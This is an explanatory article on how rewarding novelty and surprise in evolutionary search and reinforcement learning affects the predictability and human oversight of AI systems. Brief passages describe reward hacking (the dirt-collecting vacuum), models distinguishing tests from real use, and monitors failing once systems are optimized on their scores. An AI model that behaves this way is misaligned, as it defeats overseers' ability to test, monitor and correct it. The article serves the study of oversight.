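# Rewarding novelty and keeping AI behavior predictable

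## What counts as novelty, and what does oversight need to predict?

Some AI methods reward a system for doing something new. In *novelty search*, a program favors candidates that behave unlike those it has already tried. A *curiosity reward* goes to a learning agent for reaching situations that are new to it or that it predicts badly. A *diversity bonus* goes to a language model for giving answers that differ from one another. Raising a language model's *temperature* has a similar aim but involves no reward. It spreads the model's word choices more evenly, so rarer words turn up more often. Researchers use these methods to get a search out of dead ends and to find ideas that nobody supplied.

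*Oversight* is the testing, monitoring and correction by which people keep an AI system's behavior acceptable, and it depends heavily on prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field devoted to predicting AI performance and safety, treats predictability as a precondition of human control. It also acknowledges that people use AI partly for its original, unpredictable output, which seems to conflict with the need for predictability.

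### Objectives, rewards and sampling

An *objective* is the quantity that a designer tells a program to maximize. In *evolutionary search*, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one against the objective, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, training adjusts the robot's *policy*, the rule that links each situation to an action, to increase the total reward over the long run.

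A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software around it then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get different answers. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which shifts the probabilities toward answers that earned reward. A diversity bonus acts during this training.

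Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, justify rewarding novelty instead of progress by pointing to "deceptive" problems, in which poor solutions surround the best one. On these problems, a program that always takes the next improvement gets stuck on a mediocre solution.

Rewarding novelty may mean losing some control. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) contrast directed search, where the objective is more or less what the designer wants, with open-ended search, where the designer can only guess which incentives will lead to good results. They compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets conditions and then waits to see what people build. They argue that such indirect influence may be harder to steer safely, but say that existing experiments do not settle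 the question.

A directly stated objective can also lead to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

That robot's reward doesn't favor novelty, yet its behavior would still astonish its owner. Any strong optimizer can produce such surprises, so a surprise from a novelty-seeking system is weak evidence against novelty rewards until someone compares it with what an optimizer without a novelty reward would have done.

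### Four ideas that run together

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complain in *Novelty or Surprise?* that scientists use the two words more or less interchangeably. On their account, something is novel if nothing similar enough to it is stored in memory, whereas surprise requires a failed prediction. A driver who has just pressed the unlock button and finds the car door locked is surprised, even though locked car doors are familiar.

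Gravina and colleagues describe a card game that shows the difference between novelty and surprise. A dealer turns over cards one at a time while a player tries to predict the next one. If every card so far has been different, each is as novel as it can be, but the player feels little surprise because they have come to expect a card they haven't seen. When an earlier card reappears, it is less novel but more surprising.

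The same game can also illustrate diversity and randomness. *Diversity* describes the whole row of cards on the table. Ten different cards make a more diverse row than five pairs, whatever order they arrived in. *Randomness* concerns how the order came about. A dealer who arranged the deck in advance can lay out the same row that a fair shuffle might have produced, with the same novelty and diversity but without chance. That dealer is never surprised, though someone watching might be, so when we call something surprising we have to say whose prediction failed.

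Surprise can be measured in more than one way. The *surprisal* of an outcome x is −log P(x), so improbable outcomes score high. *Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation D shifts the observer's beliefs about which model M of the world is right. It is the sum over models of P(M|D) × log[P(M|D)/P(M)]. Barto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a television screen full of static. Every frame has enormous surprisal because so many patterns are equally likely, but a viewer who has accepted that the screen shows noise learns nothing from the next frame, so Bayesian surprise falls to zero. An overseer can tolerate a good deal of surprisal, but Bayesian surprise is more worrying because it means that the overseer's picture of the system was wrong.

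*Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human exploration, makes a distinction that also applies to learning agents. A state's novelty depends on how rarely it has occurred, while surprise depends on how unexpected the transition into it was, given the previous state and action. Walking through an unfamiliar door into one's own kitchen would be surprising, but the kitchen would not be novel. In the study, novelty motivated people to explore, and surprise led them to learn faster.

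How new something looks also depends on how it is described. Barto and colleagues take an example from the theorist Palm, in which a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 startles people far more than 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41. The two draws are equally probable, but few draws have such a simple description as the first. In search programs, the designer picks a few features to measure, called the *behavior descriptor*, and a behavior counts as novel only if it differs from others in those features. If the descriptor for a robot in a maze is its final position, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as identical.

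### What oversight rests on

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

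Developers learn a system's limits mostly by testing it before release. Tests only sample the system's behavior, so they help predict later behavior only if it resembles what the testers saw. That assumption is already in doubt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk, and reports that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adds that testing is periodic, while users, surroundings and attackers' tactics change continually.

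A novelty reward can keep changing a system's behavior, but only while the reward stays on. If developers train a policy with a curiosity reward and then freeze it, testers can test it like any other frozen policy. If the system keeps searching for novelty after release, test results are a much worse guide to its behavior, because every behavior the testers recorded now counts as old and the reward pushes the system away from it.

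The AI Act addresses a version of this problem. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 128* treats a high-risk system as new, and requires a new assessment, if a change may affect its compliance. For systems that continue learning, it exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and the original assessment covered. A provider could hardly list all future changes to a system that keeps seeking novelty. At best, it could state limits that those changes would stay within.

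Monitoring after release requires a description of normal behavior. Barto and colleagues describe the usual statistical method, which estimates how densely past data fill each region of the space of possibilities and flags anything that falls where the data are sparse. They object that rarity and novelty are different. This matters in practice because a crude monitor will flag a year-end accounting run, which is rare but familiar. If behavior keeps changing, the description of normal behavior becomes outdated, and the operator must either tolerate constant alarms or widen the definition of normal until the monitor misses real faults. Monitoring can also become unreliable when developers optimize a system on the monitor's scores, as Bengio and colleagues note.

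Human reviewers also have to make sense of what they see. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of the game. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant. A reviewer who could overrule AlphaGo would have had good reason to do so, and one who learned from the episode to trust strange moves would be poorly prepared to catch a strange move that was a blunder. Bengio and colleagues warn that people already tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and that many decisions come too fast for review. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that people could need inordinate effort to interpret a network design that a search invented from scratch.

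### Three grades of predictability

In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner in defence surveillance said that the outcome of an action must be predictable, and also wanted assurance that the system would not do other things on the side, like "talking to some secret server somewhere". These demands are separate, because a system could do nothing on the side and still produce an unpredictable outcome.

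Prediction comes in three grades. *Predicting the output* means knowing which output a system will give. *Predicting the frequencies* means knowing how often each kind of output will occur, without knowing which comes next. *Predicting a property* means knowing that every output will satisfy some condition, even if the outputs differ in other ways.

A fair die shows the second grade without the first. Nobody can predict the next throw, but 6,000 throws will give about 1,000 sixes, and a count outside 940 to 1,060 would be some reason to suspect the die. A strong chess program shows the third. Its opponent cannot predict its next move and, in a position nobody has played before, may have no useful frequencies to rely on either. The opponent still knows the move will be legal, because the program chooses only from legal moves.

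Frequencies are less useful when they are given as a single average. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's results depend in a simple way on how winding the road is, so its owner can keep it off the roads where it does badly. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so their owners know little beyond the average. Predictability therefore differs from reliability, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, because a failure can be predictable, and an overseer can plan around it.

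Test frequencies also cannot establish that a system never produces dangerous output. If testers run a system 10,000 times and see no dangerous output, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300 dangerous outputs. The bound also holds only if real use resembles the test.

For creative work, people often want the third grade. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company is happy for the wording to be original, even surprising, but it needs to know that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive.

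But it is hard to be as certain about a large model as about a chess program. Bengio and colleagues report that mathematical proofs of safety conditions do not yet scale to large models, and that these proofs rely on the assumption that the testing context matches the deployment context. Restricting what a system can reach, for instance by blocking it from posting to the internet, is closer to limiting a chess program to legal moves. This works only as long as the restriction holds, and it does not help when the job requires acting in the world.

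The grades of predictability can fail separately. If somebody shaves a corner off the die during the game, the old frequencies no longer hold, but every throw still lands between one and six. If somebody swaps in an eight-sided die, a throw can also land on seven or eight. Asking whether rewarding novelty makes AI unpredictable is therefore too coarse. For each way of rewarding novelty, we need to ask which grade it weakens, and whether an ordinary optimizer on the same task would have weakened it just as much.

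## How does novelty search work, and what does it leave unpredictable?

Novelty search is the simplest case to examine because it removes the objective and researchers have compared it with an ordinary optimizer on the same tasks.

### Scores that lead to dead ends

Evolutionary search improves by small steps, so it works well when each step toward a solution also raises the score. A score is *deceptive* when raising it leads the search to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but achieves nothing, and you have to push them together to get free, even though that looks like a step backward.

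The same problem can arise in a search for a robot that walks. If the score is the distance covered and none of the early candidates can walk, the highest scorer may be the one that topples farthest. The search then refines toppling. A candidate that swings its legs back and forth has the beginnings of a walk, but the search discards it if it falls sooner. Lehman and Stanley call such useful intermediate forms *stepping stones*.

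Stepping stones often look nothing like the final result. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) describes Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like and letting a program vary them. Users have bred recognizable faces, cars and butterflies, but most of their near ancestors looked like something else. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of image often failed. When researchers gave the same algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, it could not effectively reproduce them.

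Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time, so ordinary search does badly on deceptive problems by definition. Experiments can still test whether novelty search does better on those problems, and how it does on problems not chosen for being deceptive.

### Scoring a behavior by its distance from earlier ones

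To set up a novelty search, the designer chooses a behavior descriptor, such as a robot's final position, and a way to measure the distance between two behaviors. The program runs every candidate in the population and records its behavior. It then computes each candidate's novelty, written ρ(x), as the average distance to its k nearest neighbors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behavior, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviors in the current population and the *archive*. The archive is a permanent record of behaviors whose novelty exceeded a set threshold when they first appeared. The program then breeds from the most novel candidates, just as an ordinary evolutionary search breeds from the highest scorers, and repeats the cycle. It checks candidates against the goal only to determine when to stop.

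Suppose a behavior is a single number, the archive holds 1, 2 and 3, k is 2, and we ignore the rest of the population. A behavior at 2.5 is 0.5 away from its nearest neighbors, 2 and 3, so it scores 0.5. A behavior at 9 is 6 away from 3 and 7 away from 2, so it scores the average, 6.5, and the program breeds from it.

That advantage shrinks once 9 is in the archive. A second candidate at 9 then has neighbors at distances 0 and 6 and scores only 3. If it joins the archive too, a third candidate at 9 scores 0. A behavior's score therefore depends on when the search finds it, which makes it hard to predict where the search will go next.

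Novelty search is still quite different from random wandering. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen varied the mutation rate, which controls how often the program makes random changes to offspring. Higher rates made the search cover its mazes less evenly, so more randomness in the candidates' "genes" did not bring more variety in their behavior.

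### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network steered the robot using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. The ordinary search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its descriptor. Both ran on the same evolutionary method, NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A third version picked parents at random.

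Each version had 40 runs on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, where an evaluation is one robot's attempt. On the easier maze, novelty search and ordinary search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and ordinary search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 of its 40 runs.

The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move well away from the goal to reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, taking 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded. Ordinary search, which rewarded closeness to the goal, solved it in three runs and random selection in four, so rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting at random. A designer using novelty search here could have been fairly confident that a run would succeed, although the reward did not depend on the goal.

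The walking experiment was harder. The robot had two legs and no torso, and the only input to its network was whether each foot was touching the ground. Ordinary search rewarded the distance covered in 15 simulated seconds. Novelty search described each robot's behavior by the position of its center of mass, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots walked an average of 4.04 meters with novelty search and 2.88 with ordinary search. The longest walk was 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 with ordinary search.

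The distances walked also varied more with novelty search, with a standard deviation of 2.57 meters compared with 1.04 for ordinary search. A designer who switched to novelty search could expect a robot that walked farther, but would have less idea how far. About 80% of novelty runs produced a repeating, swinging walk, while more than 40% of ordinary runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps.

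Novelty search also produced smaller networks, averaging about 88 connections in the walking task, compared with 273. Their smaller size may make them easier to inspect, though even a small network can be hard to understand.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward improving a solution once it has found one, so they suggest tuning promising results with an ordinary optimizer.

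### Rewarding departures from a trend

Gravina and colleagues developed *surprise search*, which uses the same evolutionary process as novelty search but rewards distance from the behaviors the program predicts will occur next, rather than from those that have already occurred.

Suppose the behaviors in the earlier archive, 1, 2 and 3, appeared in that order, so that the trend predicts 4. A behavior at 4 has a novelty of 1.5, the average of its distances from 3 and 2, but its surprise is 0 because it matches the prediction. A behavior at 2 has a novelty of only 0.5 because the archive already contains a 2, but its surprise is 2 because it is 2 away from the prediction. Novelty search would therefore favor the robot that carries on to 4, while surprise search would favor the one that goes back to 2.

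In the maze version, the program sorts the robots' final positions into clusters. It matches each cluster with its counterpart in the previous generation, draws a line through the two centers, and extends the line by one step to predict the cluster's next center. A robot's surprise score is the average distance from its final position to the nearest one or two predictions.

This method predicts behavior by extending a straight line through two points, so its predictions are much cruder than a human observer's. A robot that returns to a corner the population left 20 generations ago may earn a high surprise score without surprising anyone who has watched the whole run. Anyone with access to the program can also compute its predictions and see which behaviors it is about to reward.

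Gravina and colleagues ran each method 100 times on Lehman and Stanley's two mazes and on two harder ones. The results on the three hardest mazes were as follows.

| Maze | Runs solved, novelty search | Runs solved, surprise search | Average evaluations, novelty search | Average evaluations, surprise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 93 | 99 | 28,493 | 23,566 |
| Very hard | 85 | 99 | 115,600 | 76,261 |
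| Extremely hard | 48 | 67 | 178,045 | 154,794 |

The difference in speed was statistically significant on the two hardest mazes, which ordinary search never solved. The predictions mattered too. A version that measured distance from the current clusters, without predicting anything, solved the extremely hard maze 39 times, and a version with random predictions never solved it.

These mazes probably make surprise search look somewhat better than it is. The researchers tuned each method on the same mazes they later used for the comparison, and tried about two dozen combinations of settings for surprise search but only six settings for novelty search.

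A second experiment is more informative about ordinary problems, because a program generated its 60 mazes at random and nobody designed them to mislead ordinary search. The researchers ran each method 50 times on every maze with fixed settings. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search on 40% of the mazes and fewer on 8%. Novelty search had more successes than ordinary search on 40% and fewer on 15%. Ordinary search was only modestly slower, averaging 84,398 evaluations per success, compared with 76,225 for novelty search and 71,865 for surprise search.

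Surprise search also built much larger networks, averaging 158 connections on the extremely hard maze compared with 42 for novelty search. Its solutions may therefore be harder to inspect.

### Keeping the best solution of each kind

Plain novelty search rewards a clumsy fall as much as a good walk if the two are equally new. *Quality-diversity search* adds a measure of quality. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define its goal as a collection of behaviors that is as diverse as possible, with each member performing as well as possible for its kind. An early method scored each candidate's performance only against its 15 nearest neighbors in behavior, so a slow but unusual creature did not have to compete with the fastest one.

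The best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe with the example of designing robots. The designer chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. The program divides the possible combinations of these features into a grid of cells. It starts with a batch of random designs, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight. From then on it repeats a simple cycle:

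1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of the design in it.
2. Test the copy to find its speed, height and weight.
3. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the design already there. Otherwise throw it away.

The result is a map with the fastest tall, heavy robot that the search found, the fastest tall, light one, and so on. Such maps let designers explore options that a search guided by an ordinary score neglects. Mouret and Clune describe an earlier project on soft robots in which evolution rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, even after the researchers tried many settings and challenges to encourage it. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots with too much of it. If the amount of bone is one axis of the map, a designer can see the best robot found at each level.

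Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The two axes of the map were a network's total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary search, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, using 20 runs of each and the same number of evaluations. In results they describe as preliminary, MAP-Elites did best on all four measures, including the best single solution and the number of cells filled. Random sampling came second at filling cells, ahead of the novelty method, which suggests that a novelty reward doesn't guarantee wide coverage.

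It is easier to predict where MAP-Elites will spend its effort than where novelty search will, because MAP-Elites chooses parents evenly from the occupied cells throughout the run. In novelty search, candidates gather in a sparse region until it becomes crowded, then move elsewhere and may later come back. Mouret and Clune say this makes it hard to predict how much effort the search will spend in each region.

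They also note that the designer can't know beforehand which cells will be filled or which design will end up in each one. A cell may stay empty because no such robot is possible or because the search failed to find one, and an empty cell looks the same in both cases. Many different designs can also fit the same cell.

### Requiring every candidate to pass a test

Novelty search can also require a minimum level of performance. Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, proposed *minimal-criteria novelty search*, after observing that organisms live in very different ways but must all survive and reproduce. The designer sets a fixed condition, and candidates that fail it cannot reproduce, however novel they are. The rest compete on novelty as usual.

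In two maze tasks, this method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or ordinary search. The condition kept the search from exploring large areas of useless behavior.

With this method, though, it can be hard to find a condition that removes useless behavior without also removing stepping stones. If every candidate in the first generation fails the condition, there is nothing to breed from, so the designer may first need to evolve a candidate specifically to pass.

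Gomes and colleagues tested a version that doesn't require choosing a fixed condition. In each generation, it scored every candidate whose ordinary fitness was below the median as zero. It did better than plain novelty search on the less deceptive mazes and worse on the highly deceptive ones, probably because the rule brings back the misleading fitness score. A robot that moves away from the goal to get around a wall is likely to fall below the median, so the search discards it.

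Unlike the other methods in this section, a fixed condition gives the designer a property that every surviving candidate has. This is a limited form of the third grade of predictability described in the previous section, because the program checks the condition only in the situations it tests. If the condition is that a robot must not touch the walls, every survivor avoided the walls in the training maze, but any of them might hit a wall in a different maze.

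*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) drops both the archive and the behavior descriptor. It evolves mazes and maze-solving agents together under a minimal criterion, and a single run produced a wide range of mazes and routes through them.

### Objections to novelty search

Novelty search can reward useless behavior when there are too many easy ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, which let robots wander into the empty space outside. A robot could then score as novel by stopping at a slightly different spot outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only five of 100 runs, and ordinary search solved it in two.

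How well novelty search works depends on more than the number of possible behaviors. In another test, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each attempt, so the descriptor contained 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance. They suggest that NEAT helped by starting with simple networks, which cannot produce most of the erratic paths that such a detailed descriptor would reward. The open maze was harder because the easiest new behaviors led away from the task.

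Adding some pressure toward the goal helps novelty search. Gomes and colleagues compared several ways of combining novelty with ordinary fitness on six mazes, with 30 runs per maze. The two most successful methods, giving novelty and fitness equal weight in a single score and treating them as separate objectives, both succeeded more often than novelty alone. The second method also covered the maze nearly as evenly as pure novelty search.

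Another objection is that novelty search's success depends heavily on the designer's choice of descriptor. When Lehman and Stanley used the robot's distance from the goal as the descriptor, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical because they were equally far from the goal, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. A crude descriptor can work well if it distinguishes the right behaviors. When they divided the maze into a grid of just 16 squares and recorded only which square the robot ended in, the search took about three times as long but still usually solved the maze.

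According to Pugh and colleagues, a good descriptor for solving a task is *aligned* with quality, meaning that finding new behaviors also tends to lead to better ones. Final position in an enclosed maze is aligned, since a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal. The number of legs on a walking creature is not, because adding legs doesn't by itself improve the walk. The designer therefore needs to know something about where solutions lie. This weakens the claim that novelty search does without an objective, because the descriptor may be a good choice only because of the goal, even though the goal isn't part of the reward.

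Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) make the most direct challenge to rewarding novelty in *Objectives Are All You Need*. They kept the objective but split it into parts. One of their tasks was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The task is deceptive because a tour that visits 63 squares may have to change almost completely to include the last one. They divided the board into regions and made the number of squares visited in each region a separate objective.

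They then chose parents by *lexicase selection*. For each parent, the program puts the objectives in a new random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first. From those, it keeps the ones that do best on the second, and so on until one candidate or no objective remains. A candidate that does very well in one corner of the board can become a parent even if its total score is poor, so the population stays varied although the method doesn't measure or reward variety.

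This method found longer tours than MAP-Elites when it used 16 or 64 objectives. In a deceptive maze, every version with a split objective reached the best possible score, unlike the single-objective version. The split versions also found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites did.

These results come from ten runs per method, and the comparison was with MAP-Elites, not with plain novelty search. Splitting the reward by time, into early and late parts of each attempt, worked about as well on the deceptive maze as splitting it by region. This suggests that the method's success didn't depend on regions providing the same information as a descriptor based on position. The method was less dependable when the aim was to cover a space of behaviors. Boldi and colleagues found that quality-diversity methods generally explored better in that case, and that the choice of how to split the objective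 mattered more.

If Boldi and colleagues' result holds more widely, designers can often get a search out of dead ends without rewarding novelty. The search would still escape through diversity, but that diversity would be a side effect of pursuing many small goals. The solutions wouldn't necessarily be easier to predict, and Boldi and colleagues did not measure whether they were.

### What the designer can foresee

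Before starting a novelty search, a designer can predict roughly how behaviors will end up spread over the descriptor, which is the second grade of predictability, predicting frequencies. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that the method behaves like uniform random search in the long run. In an enclosed maze, robots should eventually finish in all the places they can reach, with no strong preference among them.

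Actual runs explore less evenly. Gomes and colleagues scored the evenness of exploration on a scale where 1 means perfectly uniform, and the averages over their six mazes were well below 1 for every setting they tried. The prediction also depends on the space being limited. In a maze without outer walls, robots can keep finding new places indefinitely, so no finite run could cover them all.

Novelty search's broad coverage can be a problem for an overseer because the search tends to enter every region it can reach, including dangerous ones. An ordinary optimizer enters a dangerous region only if its score leads it there. If some values of the descriptor correspond to a robot damaging itself, the designer should expect novelty search to find them. This is a serious concern on real hardware, though it matters little in simulation.

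Predicting how a candidate will achieve its behavior is much harder. Different routes can lead to the same final position, and different designs can fall in the same cell of a MAP-Elites grid. However, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions for very different cells are likely to lie close together in the space of possible designs. An engineer who has studied some of these solutions may therefore have a useful idea of the others.

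Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that even after novelty search has reached every part of the behavior space, it keeps favoring "evolvable" candidates, whose altered copies readily behave in new ways. If that is right, small changes to a solution from novelty search could alter its behavior more than a designer would expect, and tests of one version would not reliably predict how the next one behaves.

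Ordinary optimization doesn't specify the means either. Lehman and Stanley's distance score left the route through the maze just as open as their descriptor did, and successful robots from both methods typically took a direct path. In the walking task, which allowed many ways to move, the two methods produced different gaits. But neither the distance score nor the descriptor included how hard the feet hit the ground or how much energy the robot used. A designer who cares about these things has to include them in the score, the descriptor or a minimal criterion, because otherwise neither kind of search controls them.

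## What happens when an agent is rewarded for being surprised?

Novelty search scores a whole attempt after it ends. In reinforcement learning, a curiosity reward works similarly but scores each step while the agent is still acting. In both methods, the same behavior usually earns less reward once it is familiar, so it is hard to predict where the agent will end up.

### Why rare rewards are a problem

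Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that led to reward, so an agent that never earns any has nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot must choose the right button out of four, ten times in a row, to open a door. Random pressing opens it about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and the robot earns no reward for a failed try, even if it missed only the last button.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in a nine-room maze based on the video game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. An ordinary learning algorithm made progress when attempts began in randomly chosen rooms, because some started close to the vest. When every attempt began at least 270 steps away by the best route, the same algorithm never solved the maze.

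A common fix is to add a bonus that the agent computes for itself. In the notation of Hou, An and Du's *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the total reward is

r = rᵉ + β × rⁱ

where rᵉ is the reward from the task, rⁱ is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts.

### How the bonuses work

The simplest bonus counts visits:

rⁱ = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting visits works on a small grid but not on game screens, because hardly any image occurs twice. Later versions use a model to estimate how familiar an image is and convert that estimate into an approximate count, so visits to similar images also raise the count.

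Pathak and colleagues rewarded prediction error instead. Their agent includes a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. The bonus is the size of the model's mistake:

rⁱ = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(sₜ₊₁) is a list of numbers that summarizes the next state, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the model's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. This formula rewards surprise, measured by the error in the agent's own predictions, whereas a visit count rewards novelty.

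The summary φ matters because images contain much that is unpredictable and irrelevant. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would never stop earning a bonus for watching them. They therefore trained a network to guess from two consecutive states which action the agent had taken between them, and used the features it learned as φ. Representing the leaves doesn't help with that guess, so training doesn't reward it.

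The agent with this bonus reached a perfect score in 66% of runs when it started in a room 350 steps from the vest. The ordinary algorithm and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded from that room. Each method had only three runs, so the 66% figure is rough.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a stranger thing to predict:

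rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target f is a neural network with random weights that never change, and x is the image the agent sees. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's images to match f's output. The outputs are arbitrary, but f̂ copies f well on images like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. Although the reward uses a prediction error, it is a reward for novelty because the formula does not include how the agent got to x.

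Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The bonus didn't help on Pitfall!, another Atari game, where neither agent found any positive reward.

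Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a different idea in 1991, which was to reward *learning progress*:

rⁱ = error before learning − error after learning

An agent with this bonus earns the most reward by going where its predictions are improving. Burda and colleagues thought such methods needed too much computation to use at large scale, which was one reason they looked for an alternative.

### The noisy TV

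Suppose a screen shows 1 or 0 according to the toss of a fair coin. The best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Now suppose a corridor always leads to the same view, written as 1. If a model starts by predicting 0.5 for both, its squared error for the corridor also starts at 0.25, but it can fall toward 0 as the model learns to predict 1.

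| Updates | Corridor: prediction | Corridor: squared error | Corridor: learning progress | Coin: squared error | Coin: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

A prediction-error bonus settles at 0.25 per step at the screen and zero in the corridor, so the agent stays at the screen. A learning-progress bonus ends at zero in both places. The agent receives a total of 0.25 in the corridor while the model is learning, and then has no reason to stay there.

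Researchers call this trap the *noisy TV*, after a television showing static. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently.

Pathak and colleagues had earlier covered 40% of their agent's view with static, and it still achieved a perfect score. The remote control probably explains the difference. Their agent couldn't affect the static, so φ could leave it out. In the maze, one version of the agent used the same kind of features, but the channel depended on its actions, so training the features to identify those actions favored including the television.

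An agent can fall into the same trap without a television. Burda and colleagues used a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, which stops agents from simply memorizing a sequence of moves. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary its model could never predict whether one more step would take it through. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus.

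The problem can lie in the reward itself, so better training wouldn't necessarily help. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display shows random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows. Inspecting gives strictly more information, since anyone who knows the rule can generate such outputs without the display.

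Viteri and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes a standard reward for surprising observations skips the inspection. Every policy that maximizes their count-based bonus over a run of at least 64 steps also skips it. A stronger optimizer would therefore choose the display more reliably. Rewarding the agent for gaining information about the world can avoid this mistake. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability, a policy that explores strictly better always gains more total information over an unlimited run.

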